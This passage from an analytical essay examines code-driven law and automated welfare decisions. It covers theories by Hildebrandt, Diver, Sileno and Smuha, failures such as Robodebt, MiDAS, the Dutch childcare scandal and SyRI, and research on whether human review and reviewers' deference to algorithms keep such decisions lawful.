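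Rotterdam accidentally exposed a welfare model to rival framings. The model selected benefit recipients for re-examination, and journalists at Lighthouse Reports began investigating it in 2021. Dechesne (2026) writes in *Of Bytes, Rights and Rites* that the city sent them information about the algorithm and, by mistake, the model's training data. The journalists concluded that the model discriminated by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood. Its inputs included the length of a person's last romantic relationship and how often the person had emailed the city. Experts told the journalists that the model performed little better than random selection, and the city stopped using it.

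Dechesne, who sat on an expert committee that examined the case, suggests that AI would be better used to find patterns in the data that show where an official process fails people. Single mothers, for example, might often miss appointments that clash with taking their children to school. A missed appointment would then be weak evidence that a mother is not entitled to benefits, and the office should change its timetable instead. Dechesne's proposal is a rival framing in Hildebrandt's sense, because it uses the same records to examine the office instead of the claimant.

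### Digisprudence

Laurence Diver, who describes code-driven law as computational legalism, has also developed digisprudence, a more general theory of what makes code legitimate, whether it is written by governments or private companies. Hicks (2022) summarises the theory's starting points in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*. Code can control behaviour more directly than law can, and its effects need not be compatible with the law. Norms that govern citizens should meet certain formal standards even if they come from code. The design process must also be legitimate, and its legitimacy has to be secured before anyone uses the code, because people have little scope to reinterpret code afterwards.

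Diver lists what legitimate code must "afford", or make possible. Applied to the two-adult program, the list would require roughly the following:

- **Transparency:** Ms A can learn where the condition came from, what it is for and how it works.
- **Oversight:** somebody can use that information to hold the office to account.
- **Choice:** she has some say in whether and how the condition applies to her.
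- **Intelligibility, supported by delay:** she has time to understand what is happening before it takes effect.
- **Contestability:** she can dispute the result and the condition. Diver treats this as the overarching concern.

Choice is the hardest of these to provide in a benefits office, because someone who cannot pay her rent has no other office to go to. Delay is much easier, since the office could send a warning and wait two weeks before acting on a fraud flag. If two weeks' benefit is €300, and 160 of the 650 flagged households are not entitled to it, the office would risk €48,000, some of which it could recover. The other 490 households, which are entitled to the benefit, would have a chance to reply before they lost anything.

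Hicks argues that computer security can supply the evidence that oversight requires. He describes Certificate Transparency, a system that protects the digital certificates browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. Issuers record their certificates in public logs where any tampering can be detected. Anybody can inspect the logs, but in practice only browser makers can punish an issuer, by refusing to trust its certificates. DigiNotar, an issuer that suffered a security breach, went bankrupt shortly after losing that trust, but this mechanism did not compensate the users harmed by false certificates from the breach.

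A tamper-evident log of every stopped benefit would have the same strength and weakness. It could show that the office had changed the program after Ms A complained. But it would help restore her benefit only if she could obtain the relevant entry and put it before someone with the power to act on it.

### Rules as code

Supporters of rules as code differ on how far governments should go in writing rules for computers. The legislative drafter Matthew Waddington has the modest aim of marking up the logic of a statute so that drafters can spot inconsistencies and readers can follow its exceptions. New Zealand's Better Rules project brought policy officials, drafters and programmers into one team, which concluded that working this way lets a government put a policy into effect faster and respond to change more easily. More ambitious supporters propose "digital-first" law, in which the coded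 version would be the authoritative one.

In his study for the COHUBICOL project, *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, Diver assesses these approaches in three stages, according to how much they could change the law itself.

At the first stage, drafters tag the parts of a legal document so that a computer can recognise a section or the date it came into force. The United Kingdom's public database of legislation works this way. A tenants' adviser can use such data to find the wording that applied on the day a payment stopped. Diver sees real benefits and little danger, as long as the tags describe the structure of the text and not its meaning.

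At the second stage, software checks the logic of a draft. Suppose a bill reduces housing benefit for a claimant who lives with "a partner or an adult child who has an income". It is unclear whether the last four words apply to the partner. When a programmer tries to code the sentence, the drafters will notice the ambiguity and can reword the sentence. Parliament still enacts a text, and people can still argue about who counts as a partner. Diver thinks that such checks can improve legal protection, because nobody should need a court to resolve an accidental ambiguity in the grammar.

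At the third stage, governments write rules in special programming languages and run them on computers. In Catala, a language created for French tax law, a lawyer and a programmer write the code together, next to the legal text it translates. The Dutch tax authority uses RegelSpraak, which looks like ordinary Dutch but permits only one interpretation of each rule. Diver warns that this resemblance may mislead people into thinking the code is the law. If parliament enacted the code itself and published a readable version generated from it, citizens would be interpreting the readable version while computers applied the code.

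Diver concludes that such systems should never have legal effect. His best argument is that when a court finds a gap in a coded law, a programmer, probably one working for the executive, must interpret the judgment and change the code. The executive would then decide what the ruling means, although the court was supposed to have the last word. Officials interpret judgments today too, but a claimant can check their guidelines against the statute and the judgment. A claimant can still do this if the code is only a tool without legal effect, so the code's legal status matters more than the quality of the programming language.

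The status must also be clear to users. Waddington distinguishes a program that answers "what does the act say?" from one that answers "what are my rights?". If an online benefits calculator tells Ms A that she is "not entitled", she may take this as a ruling and never apply. Diver wants designers to state the limits of such outputs and to keep up with court rulings that change what the statute means. He also fears a two-tier system in which people who cannot afford a lawyer have to rely on standard answers from software. Many of these people have no lawyer now, so a cautious calculator might still be an improvement.

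### Sileno's answer to Hildebrandt

The computer scientist Sileno (2024), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, thinks that Hildebrandt exaggerates the difference between text, code and data. With any learned model, people can ask whether the old cases represent the new ones and whether the labels still mean what they did. With a coded rule, they can ask whether the programmers considered all the relevant facts and translated the law correctly. They don't need to understand the algorithm to ask any of these questions. Software can seem to guarantee legal certainty only to people who forget what may go wrong with it.

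This is correct, but Ms A cannot necessarily contest a decision just because somebody can ask a question about it. She needs a copy of the statute to argue about the word "partner", and she needs the old cases to argue that they do not represent her. Hildebrandt also accepts that people can challenge a program's output in court as long as the program remains subject to law. Much of the disagreement is therefore about cost and access.

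Hildebrandt complains that code combines enactment, interpretation and application, and Sileno asks why engineers could not design them to be separate. His main contribution is a proposal to do this through "normware", a level of design alongside hardware and software. Normware consists of the parts of a system that guide behaviour, classify things or set expectations, including learned models as well as written policies. Sileno calls a system code-driven if it simply carries out its instructions, and code-guided if other directives can override them.

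In a code-guided benefits system, one component might record that two adults live at Ms A's address, while another contains an earlier court ruling that siblings are not partners. The two conflict, so the system would apply a rule of priority or refer the case to a person. Sileno wants such systems to have "intervention points", where people with the right authority can appeal against a single result or overrule the process that produced it. He compares the role of human courts to that of higher courts, supervising the computers below them.

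Sileno's proposal resembles legal protection by design more than the title of his article suggests. The main difference is that he would conduct more of the dispute inside the computer, and might let artificial agents help with testing and auditing. Hildebrandt could ask who wrote the rules of priority and whether Ms A can contest those too. Sileno partly anticipates this, accepting that nobody can be sure a formal version of the law is right and that people can also contest the rules for resolving conflicts. He opposes a strong central standard for coding the law because organisations could use it to deny responsibility for their decisions, and any mistake in it would spread to all of them. He also admits that none of the many languages for coding norms is generally accepted.

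### Law that AI agents can read

Newer proposals deal with AI agents, which act without a person approving every step. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that existing technical standards can confirm that an agent has access to a system, but not under whose legal authority it acts. They propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in which a register would tie every agent to an identified person or company. The agent's owner would attach contracts and policies to it, each pairing ordinary legal wording with clauses that a computer can evaluate. These could also refer to the legislation and court decisions in force at the time.

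Before each regulated act, a component called the legal interlock would check the clauses and either allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person, or forward it to a central system that holds the missing information. If the owner revoked an agent's authority, every agent to which it had delegated work would lose authority too. Once other organisations' systems received the revocation, they would reject all of these agents.

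If a housing office used such an agent, the record could show which clause the interlock had applied and whether a named official had approved the result. Ms A would need both facts for a challenge. But the architecture is mainly meant to settle who is responsible when organisations' agents deal with one another, and the leading example is a payment between a bank's agent and a corporate customer's agent. The public register would not contain names, so she might need a legal order to learn who was behind an agent. Even if the interlock correctly confirmed that the office had authorised its agent to apply the two-adult condition, the condition could still be unlawful.

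Most of the paper's authors work for a company that has applied for patents on the architecture. This is a reason to want independent evidence, though it does not refute their argument. Blycha and colleagues themselves list empirical validation among the open questions.

### Few tests on the people affected

The other proposals are also largely untested. Hildebrandt planned to develop examples of legal protection by design through thought experiments, without building the systems. Sileno describes his contribution as primarily conceptual, and Diver thinks it will take time to learn whether rules as code improves access to justice. None of the three reports a test in which claimants used such a tool to contest a decision.

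A pilot in Amsterdam comes closer to a practical test, although it tested a different kind of protection. The city wanted a model that would lead to fewer investigations of welfare applicants, with a higher share ending in rejection. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than caseworkers. The developers used techniques to reduce bias, took account of legal requirements and went through several rounds of feedback. Dechesne calls the effort laudable but reports that, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model's performance worsened on every measure during the pilot. The pilot shows that a model can fall short in live use even after its developers have followed the best advice available, though one failure cannot show that careful design is useless.

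The pilot measured how well the model selected people, but not whether those people could challenge the result. Testing that would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give several hundred volunteers invented benefit decisions, some of which contained a mistake about the facts or the law. Half the volunteers would receive an ordinary letter. The others would also receive the statutory ground, the data used and a way to enter missing facts. The researchers would count how many people in each group found the mistake and persuaded a reviewer to correct it. They would also need correct decisions to check whether the tool merely encouraged everyone to appeal, which would lengthen the queue for people like Ms A.

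## What went wrong when governments automated decisions

Amsterdam found the faults in its model during a pilot, but Australia, Michigan and the Dutch tax authority demanded money from tens of thousands of people before anyone stopped them. The systems ranged from simple arithmetic to a model trained on old files, so comparing them can help show whether the harm comes from learned rules, from software of any kind, or from policies that officials could have carried out by hand. These cases are no guide to how often automation fails, because journalists and courts have little reason to investigate programs that work correctly.

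### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their wages. It did not use machine learning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the rule the scheme followed. Software took the annual wages that employers had reported to the tax office, divided them evenly among the fortnights of the year, and compared the average with what the person had declared for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that the declaration was correct, and demanded the money back if they did not.

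Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. (These rates are invented.) She truthfully declares no earnings and is correctly paid A$7,800 over 13 fortnights, so she owes nothing. Robodebt's averaging spreads her A$13,000 in wages over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$500 in each fortnight on benefits. That would have reduced her benefit to A$400 a fortnight, so the program calculates a debt of A$2,600. Robodebt also added a 10 per cent penalty, which brings the demand to A$2,860.

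Averaging works for people whose pay is the same all year. But many benefit recipients do not work standard full-time hours, as Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report on the scheme, explained on Austaxpolicy. Students fare especially badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. Its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains that the Social Security Act based entitlement on a person's actual earnings in each fortnight, so that people would get help when they needed it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how officials assessed income would not change.

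Averaging was sometimes lawful. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, officials had occasionally used it before, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that her income was regular. But a departmental analysis in 2014 had found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount officials calculated by hand. The department therefore had evidence before the scheme began that the method was unreliable, although the figure does not show how many people owed nothing or how large the differences were.

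Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and asking employers for details where necessary. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. It asked people about wages from up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for six months. In the pilots, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact. By late January 2017, the online system had raised debts based on averages against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had dealt with.

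Within months, newspapers and social media were full of accounts of mistaken debts. Some people first heard of their alleged debts from a debt collector. But the scheme continued for almost three more years, partly because of how the department handled appeals. On 8 March 2017, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging did not provide enough evidence for a debt. The department did not appeal. It corrected the debts of people who won such cases and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other claimants could not easily find out about these wins.

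In Hildebrandt's terms, these people had contestability without closure, and the department tried to prevent a final ruling. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted an opinion that the method was not permissible, but nobody asked for a final version. When a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case. The government did not settle a second case, Amato, until the Solicitor-General advised against averaging that September. In settling, it accepted a court declaration that averages alone could not establish a debt. The minister announced the end of the practice on 19 November 2019, 32 months after the tribunal's ruling.

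The Commonwealth Ombudsman had also investigated in 2017 and concluded that the system followed the law. Ministers cited his report for years. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one former official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It referred neither official for prosecution because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

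The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled the debts, which totalled A$1.751 billion. A class action settlement added about A$112 million in 2022. The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. The Federal Court then approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The broadcaster SBS reports that about 125,000 people will share it, which averages A$3,800 each. Those who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

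### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan had made nearly the same arithmetic mistake in 2013. Its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to compare people's claims with employers' records. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the program could spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost her job would appear to have hidden $500 of income in each of the remaining eight weeks.

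When the system found a discrepancy of this kind, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information. If she did not answer within ten days, or gave an answer that the program's rules did not accept, the system recorded fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

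State law allowed the agency to punish fraud, but fraud requires intent, and overlooking a message does not show intent. The program had replaced this legal requirement with a condition a computer could check. It also took people's money without the notice and hearing that the US Constitution requires.

In 2017 the agency reported on its review of 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years, about 44,000 of which were wrong. Software alone had made 40,195 of the findings, and 85 per cent of those were wrong. An official had been involved in the other 22,589, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. This suggests that involving a person was far from enough to prevent mistakes. The difference between the two error rates does not measure how much the officials helped, because the agency had not divided the cases at random and the officials may have received easier ones.

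People had 30 days to appeal, but many first learned of the finding when the state took their tax refund. Lawyers who kept hearing the same story from clients helped expose the system, and state auditors also criticised it. A group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in 2015. The agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone that year, and a 2017 settlement committed it to completing the review. The state returned about $21 million. Other claimants sued for damages. Their case went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice, and in 2022 the court ruled that they could seek damages for a violation of due process. The state then settled for $20 million.

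### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance, with few checks, and settled the exact amount later. It became much stricter after the discovery in 2013 that criminals had been defrauding the state of benefits. The statute said that a parent owed the entire amount of any recovery, and the authority treated this as "all or nothing", as Smuha (2024) explains in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*. A parent who could not prove some of the childcare hours, or part of her own contribution, had to repay the whole year's allowance, even if she had acted in good faith.

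Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the allowance covered 90 per cent of it, and a mother could prove that she had paid €9,700 of it. If the authority had reduced her allowance in proportion, she would have kept €8,730 and repaid €270. Under the all-or-nothing reading, she had to repay the full €9,000.

Software played a smaller part here than in Australia or Michigan. From 2013 the tax authority used a model, trained on earlier files, to score applications and send the riskiest to an official. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the official did not learn why a score was high. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as an indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related violations. But officials also chose targets themselves. In the best-known investigation they suspected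 a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the allowances of more than 200 families who used it.

Appeals failed for years because the courts agreed with the authority. The Council of State, the highest administrative court in such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the same legislation allowed proportional repayment. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that the administrative courts had neglected their duty to protect individuals. The case is uncomfortable for Hildebrandt, who gives the last word to an independent court. The wording had always been open to a milder reading, but the judges did not adopt it until many families had lost their savings and some had had their children taken into care.

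A persistent lawyer, a critical report by the national ombudsman in 2017, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws exposed the affair. The government resigned over it in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and each receives at least €30,000 and has many debts cancelled. The 40,000 figure includes victims of the policy as a whole, so it does not measure the model's error rate.

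### SyRI

SyRI, or System Risk Indication, was a separate Dutch programme for finding people who might be cheating on benefits, taxes or labour rules. Unlike Robodebt, it had an explicit legal basis, in legislation that let agencies combine 17 categories of data about the residents of a chosen area, including their work, housing, debts and education. Software compared the records with a risk model and produced a report on anyone who seemed worth investigating. The report did not change anybody's benefit, but agencies could keep it for up to two years and did not have to tell the person about it.

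Since the people in the reports could hardly appeal, civil rights groups and the trade union federation FNV sued the state over the legislation itself. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. But the state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so the court could not check whether the interference with people's privacy was proportionate. The court also could not rule out discrimination, which worried the judges because agencies had used SyRI only in "problem districts". It could not verify the state's claim that the model did not learn from data, and noted that the legislation would have allowed one that did.

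For the same reason, the judgment contains no error rate. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* had reported in 2019 that SyRI had not uncovered a single case of fraud. The state did not appeal, and the ruling ended the programme but did not compensate anyone. SyRI is the only one of these four systems that a court stopped mainly because nobody outside the government could examine it, and the court could do so without identifying anyone who had received a wrong result.

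### A French risk score

Cnaf, the French family benefits agency, scores recipients to decide whose files to check. According to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the system analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates more than 13 million scores a month. The group says that unemployment and a low income raise the score. Fifteen organisations challenged the system in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and ten more joined them in January 2026. La Quadrature du Net reports that the French ombudsperson, in an opinion to the court, supported their claim of discrimination.

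It seems perverse to treat a low income as suspicious when it is often the reason someone qualifies for help. The agency could answer that people with small, changing incomes have to make more declarations, and so make more mistakes, and that a score only leads to a check. That is a fair defence of a single check, but if the system keeps choosing the same people, they bear most of the stress and repayment demands, while similar mistakes by wealthier families go unnoticed.

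The trade union federation Solidaires says that an internal 2025 Cnaf study recognised discriminatory effects, and that the agency had earlier refused to release the source code. Cnaf has since set up an ethics committee that includes user associations. Since the beginning of 2026 it has used a new model, which it published in January, but the lawsuit concerns the 2018 model that this one replaced. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that it had requested the old model on 28 January and was still waiting for an answer. Replacing a criticised model is sensible, but it does not help the people selected by the old one unless they can still examine the old one.

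### Automation without a scandal

Since 2015, Austria has paid family allowance for many newborn children without an application, and no scandal comparable to Robodebt has followed. When a birth enters the civil register, the data go to the tax office. If they show that the family meets the conditions, the software grants the allowance and the office writes to the parents. If something is missing, the office asks for it, and parents can always apply in the ordinary way.

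In the Austrian cases, there are few conditions to check and the register usually contains the relevant facts. The law expressly permits the procedure. Because the software grants a payment, missing data leads to a request for information rather than a debt. An official may still need to sort out claims from families whose parents work in different countries. Austria's success is therefore evidence that automation can apply some rules well, but it is little evidence of how well automation would handle decisions about disability or fraud.

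France offers a more direct contrast with Robodebt. Under a reform called *solidarité à la source*, the benefits agency, Cnaf, fills in recipients' income declarations with recent data from employers and others, and people can correct them before it calculates the benefit. Cnaf's *La Cour des comptes certifie les comptes 2025 de la branche Famille* (2026) says that this has made declarations more reliable, though the agency is judging its own reform and the national auditors still attached a reservation to its accounts. Letting people correct the data first is clearly better than what happened in Australia, where they had to correct it five years later, when they already faced a debt.

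### Code, learned rules or policy?

| System | Rule | Learned from data? | Main fault | Possible on paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Average wages establish a debt | No | No power under the statute | Yes, for far fewer people |
| MiDAS | An unanswered questionnaire establishes fraud | No | Wrong condition and no fair hearing | Yes, more slowly |
| Dutch childcare allowance | A small gap in proof means full repayment; a model selects files | Only the selection | Disproportionate repayment; discrimination in selection | Yes, apart from the scoring |
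| SyRI | Combined data identify people to investigate | Unknown | Secrecy | Hardly |
| French risk score | A score selects files to check | Yes | Alleged discrimination | Hardly |

MiDAS fits Hildebrandt's account of code best. Deciding whether someone committed fraud requires a judgment about what they intended, and the programmers replaced that judgment with a condition that did not account for why people miss deadlines. Smuha describes a similar system in Indiana that treated even a missed phone call from a caseworker as a refusal to cooperate and denied people benefits for it.

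Robodebt only partly fits Hildebrandt's argument. The program combined interpretation and enforcement, as she fears, and few people saw a human being before the demand arrived. But the statute clearly required the use of fortnightly income, and any official who read it carefully could see that an annual average was different. The case supports her view that a written statute gives people a standard for judging a program. It also weakens the reply that programmers can correct software overnight, since the department could have done so at any time and chose not to.

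The learned rules cause the kind of trouble that Bayamlıoğlu and Leenes describe. The Dutch parliament never decided that foreign parents were more suspicious than Dutch ones. SyRI's legislation named the data that agencies could combine but not what would count as a risk, so its decision rule escaped public debate even if people wrote the model by hand. In the clearest example, Idaho used a statistical formula to set budgets for disabled adults. Smuha reports that an indication of "other neurological impairment" reduced a person's budget by $8,095. No legislator would have proposed this cut, and a caseworker would have noticed that it was absurd.

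Some failures can be explained without either theory. Smuha mentions a flaw in a Swedish system that wrongly stopped the benefits of about 70,000 unemployed people. She also cites Britain's Universal Credit, a monthly benefit whose software did not allow for how often employers pay people, so it overestimated their earnings in some months and underestimated them in others. Robodebt and MiDAS also put wages in the wrong period. The error is simple, but it mainly affects people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits.

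The Dutch repayments would have happened without computers, because officials and judges had adopted the all-or-nothing rule themselves. Officials could also have averaged incomes with a calculator, and in 2015 the Australian department did run a manual version of Robodebt. But staff shortages had limited how many people a bad policy could harm, and software removed that limit. The scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken more than 43 years to review at the old rate of 20,000 a year.

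In these cases, the largest proven losses came from simple rules and harsh policies, so a ban on machine learning alone would not have stopped Robodebt or MiDAS. This does not mean that learned rules are safer. They were mostly used to choose whom to investigate, and someone visited by an inspector may never find out why, while a wrong demand for A$2,860 is much easier to notice and report to a newspaper.

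### Smuha's "algorithmic rule by law"

In *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, Smuha (2026) argues that such systems can turn the rule of law into rule by law, in which authorities still use the law but it no longer protects people from them. She says this can happen on purpose or through negligence, as in the Dutch scandal, where software extended the reach of a policy that was already legalistic. She deliberately chose harmful examples and does not claim that every system has these effects, so her argument is better tested by checking whether the harm came about in the way she describes. She identifies five "pathologies".

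The first, the *primacy of techno-rationality*, means that authorities put efficiency above rights and treat applying the law as a technical problem. In Robodebt, for example, staff left a telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online, which was essential to the expected savings. However, ministers had been looking for savings in welfare before anybody designed the program, so the software did not create this priority.

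Smuha uses the term *supremacy of coders* to mean that power moves from trained officials to the few people who design the system. Australian compliance officers did lose power. They had once examined files and contacted employers, but under Robodebt they had to direct callers to a website. Their power went to senior officials, who chose averaging and kept it after lawyers had warned against it, so a reform aimed at programmers would have missed the people most responsible. Smuha partly allows for this by including the people who pay the coders among those who gain power. Contractors may have had more influence in Michigan, which hired private companies to build MiDAS.

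The phrase *automation of legalism* describes the Dutch case better than it describes Robodebt or MiDAS, although Dutch officials and courts were being legalistic without a computer's help. The Australian statute required the use of people's actual income, so following it strictly would have protected them. Robodebt and MiDAS rigidly applied conditions that no legislature had enacted, so they were a failure of legality more than an excess of legalism.

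The cases give more support to the *deficit of accountability*, the difficulty that courts, parliaments and citizens have in overseeing such systems. The Hague court could not examine SyRI's model, and Robodebt's notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt. But secrecy does not always come from technology. Robodebt's calculation relied on an average, which anyone can understand, but the Ombudsman lacked an honest account of the legal advice.

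*Systemic vulnerability* means that a later government can quickly change the software and use it for other purposes. None of the four main cases tests this. Smuha's evidence comes from a US immigration agency, whose software helped officials decide whether to detain people. After Donald Trump became president and ordered more detentions, the agency removed the software's option to recommend release. The order alone would have changed officials' decisions, but the altered software left them less room to make an exception.

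Smuha also argues that individual complaints cannot deal with a faulty system, because a court that reviews one decision usually leaves the others standing. Robodebt fit her argument for 32 months, but two lawsuits by individuals, Masterton and Amato, finally ended it. In Michigan, a union and a few claimants obtained a review of everyone's fraud findings, and in The Hague, campaigners challenged the legislation without needing a victim. Complaints worked only when they put the rule itself before someone who could end it, because otherwise the authority could settle each one and keep the rule.

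The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia's review tribunal publish first-level social security decisions that reach significant conclusions of law. It also proposed a body with the power to audit automated decisions. Publication would cost less than a new body, and it might have shortened the scheme considerably, because welfare advisers across the country could have cited the March 2017 ruling as soon as it was published.

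## Does human review keep a decision lawful?

In Michigan, officials took part in more than a third of the fraud findings that the agency later reviewed, and 44 per cent of the findings involving officials were still wrong. Yet many laws rely on human review, in which a person checks the software's output before it takes effect or after a complaint. Lawmakers expect the reviewer to notice unusual cases, apply the statute and take responsibility for the result, while the office keeps most of the speed it gained from the software.

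Human review fails if the reviewer checks the wrong thing. An official who only confirms that the register shows two adults at Ms A's address will approve an unlawful decision if the second adult is her brother.

### What the policies ask for

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on such oversight. Twenty restrict only decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. The SCHUFA ruling has since made that limit harder to exploit in Europe. Another 14 require that a person keep discretion over the final decision. Most of these concern risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare, and some come from the scores' developers. The remaining seven require "meaningful" oversight. None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers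 must be able to disagree with the system, understand it and consider all the relevant information.

Green concluded that most of the evidence was against all three approaches. People often failed to recognise bad advice, and explanations of how an algorithm worked did not reliably help them. He also argued that the policies do harm by making a poor system look safe and shifting the blame to whoever operates it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The investigators had been careless, but they had not chosen the system, which the chief himself had admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

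Green finds a contradiction in the *Loomis* judgment too. The Wisconsin court accepted the risk score partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. There is no reason to show judges a score that may never change a sentence. If the score may change one, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough to do so.

### Deferring to software, or agreeing with it

Automation bias means deferring to software instead of examining the case oneself. People may overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite evidence against it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, gives a medical example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Even very experienced radiologists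 were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in public administration and did not find it. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants assessed teachers with the help of a prediction that contradicted other evidence. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The first group was no more likely to follow the prediction than the second, but both groups could have trusted it too much.

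The second experiment, with 904 people, also tested selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits one's views. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. That experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, although some participants may have guessed what the researchers were testing.

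More recent experiments with language models and simulated AI advice have mostly concerned hiring and lending. At the University of Washington, participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations, some of which were biased. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations indicated their race, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that participants followed biased advice about nine times in ten.

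The American participants had no evidence against the recommendation, because the candidates were equally good, so their deference is less surprising than it sounds. The Dutch participants did have such evidence. A benefits official who sees only Ms A's score is in a similar position to the American participants, but if her file also contains the man's lease, the official is more like the Dutch participants.

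The European Commission tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. Its researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI system or one programmed to be fair. Participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whichever system it came from. The fair system reduced gender bias, but participants' own biases still affected their choices, and bias by nationality remained. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

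These reviewers rejected almost half of the advice, but they did not reject discriminatory advice more often than other advice. A biased recommendation about one applicant may look ordinary. A loan officer can hardly detect the bias without comparing many applicants, so reviewing each file more carefully would not solve the problem.

### Judges who disagree with the score

American judges have often departed from risk scores, but Green reports that this typically led to worse outcomes. In several places, judges frequently detained defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score, so introducing the scores increased racial disparities in detention. This evidence comes from real courts, which makes it more relevant than evidence from laboratory tasks.

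Judges' use of scores can also change over time. In Kentucky, a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Megan Stevenson found that they released somewhat more defendants at first but gradually returned to their old habits. A six-month pilot might therefore have overstated the law's lasting effect.

Something the score leaves out may also justify departing from it. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, where a tool rated young offenders as risky partly because of their age. Judges were often lenient to them anyway. Their leniency looks like an error if the only aim is to prevent reoffending, but a judge may also consider blame, which the tool does not measure, and think a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old.

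Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could also judge the case from other information, such as the caller's account. The study is good evidence that people can correct software, but it does not show that an official whose only information is the score could do the same.

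### When the software also gives reasons

An official who sees only a score of 0.82 knows that she has not yet seen a reason to stop Ms A's benefit. A language model could write a two-page letter explaining that the neighbour's report and the rising water bill indicate a shared household. The letter might cite the right section of the statute and still be wrong if, for example, it omits the man's lease. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that agencies and courts may accept such explanations without recognising that they are unreliable, and recommends tying them to material in the record that somebody can verify. If each statement linked to its source, the official could check the water bill in seconds, but she would still have to search the file for evidence the letter left out.

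Green cites earlier experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Those explanations were simpler than a well-written legal argument, so the results only suggest a risk with language models. Human reviewers also face a difficulty that *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* describes for AI judges: they should be open to a compelling legal argument without being too impressionable.

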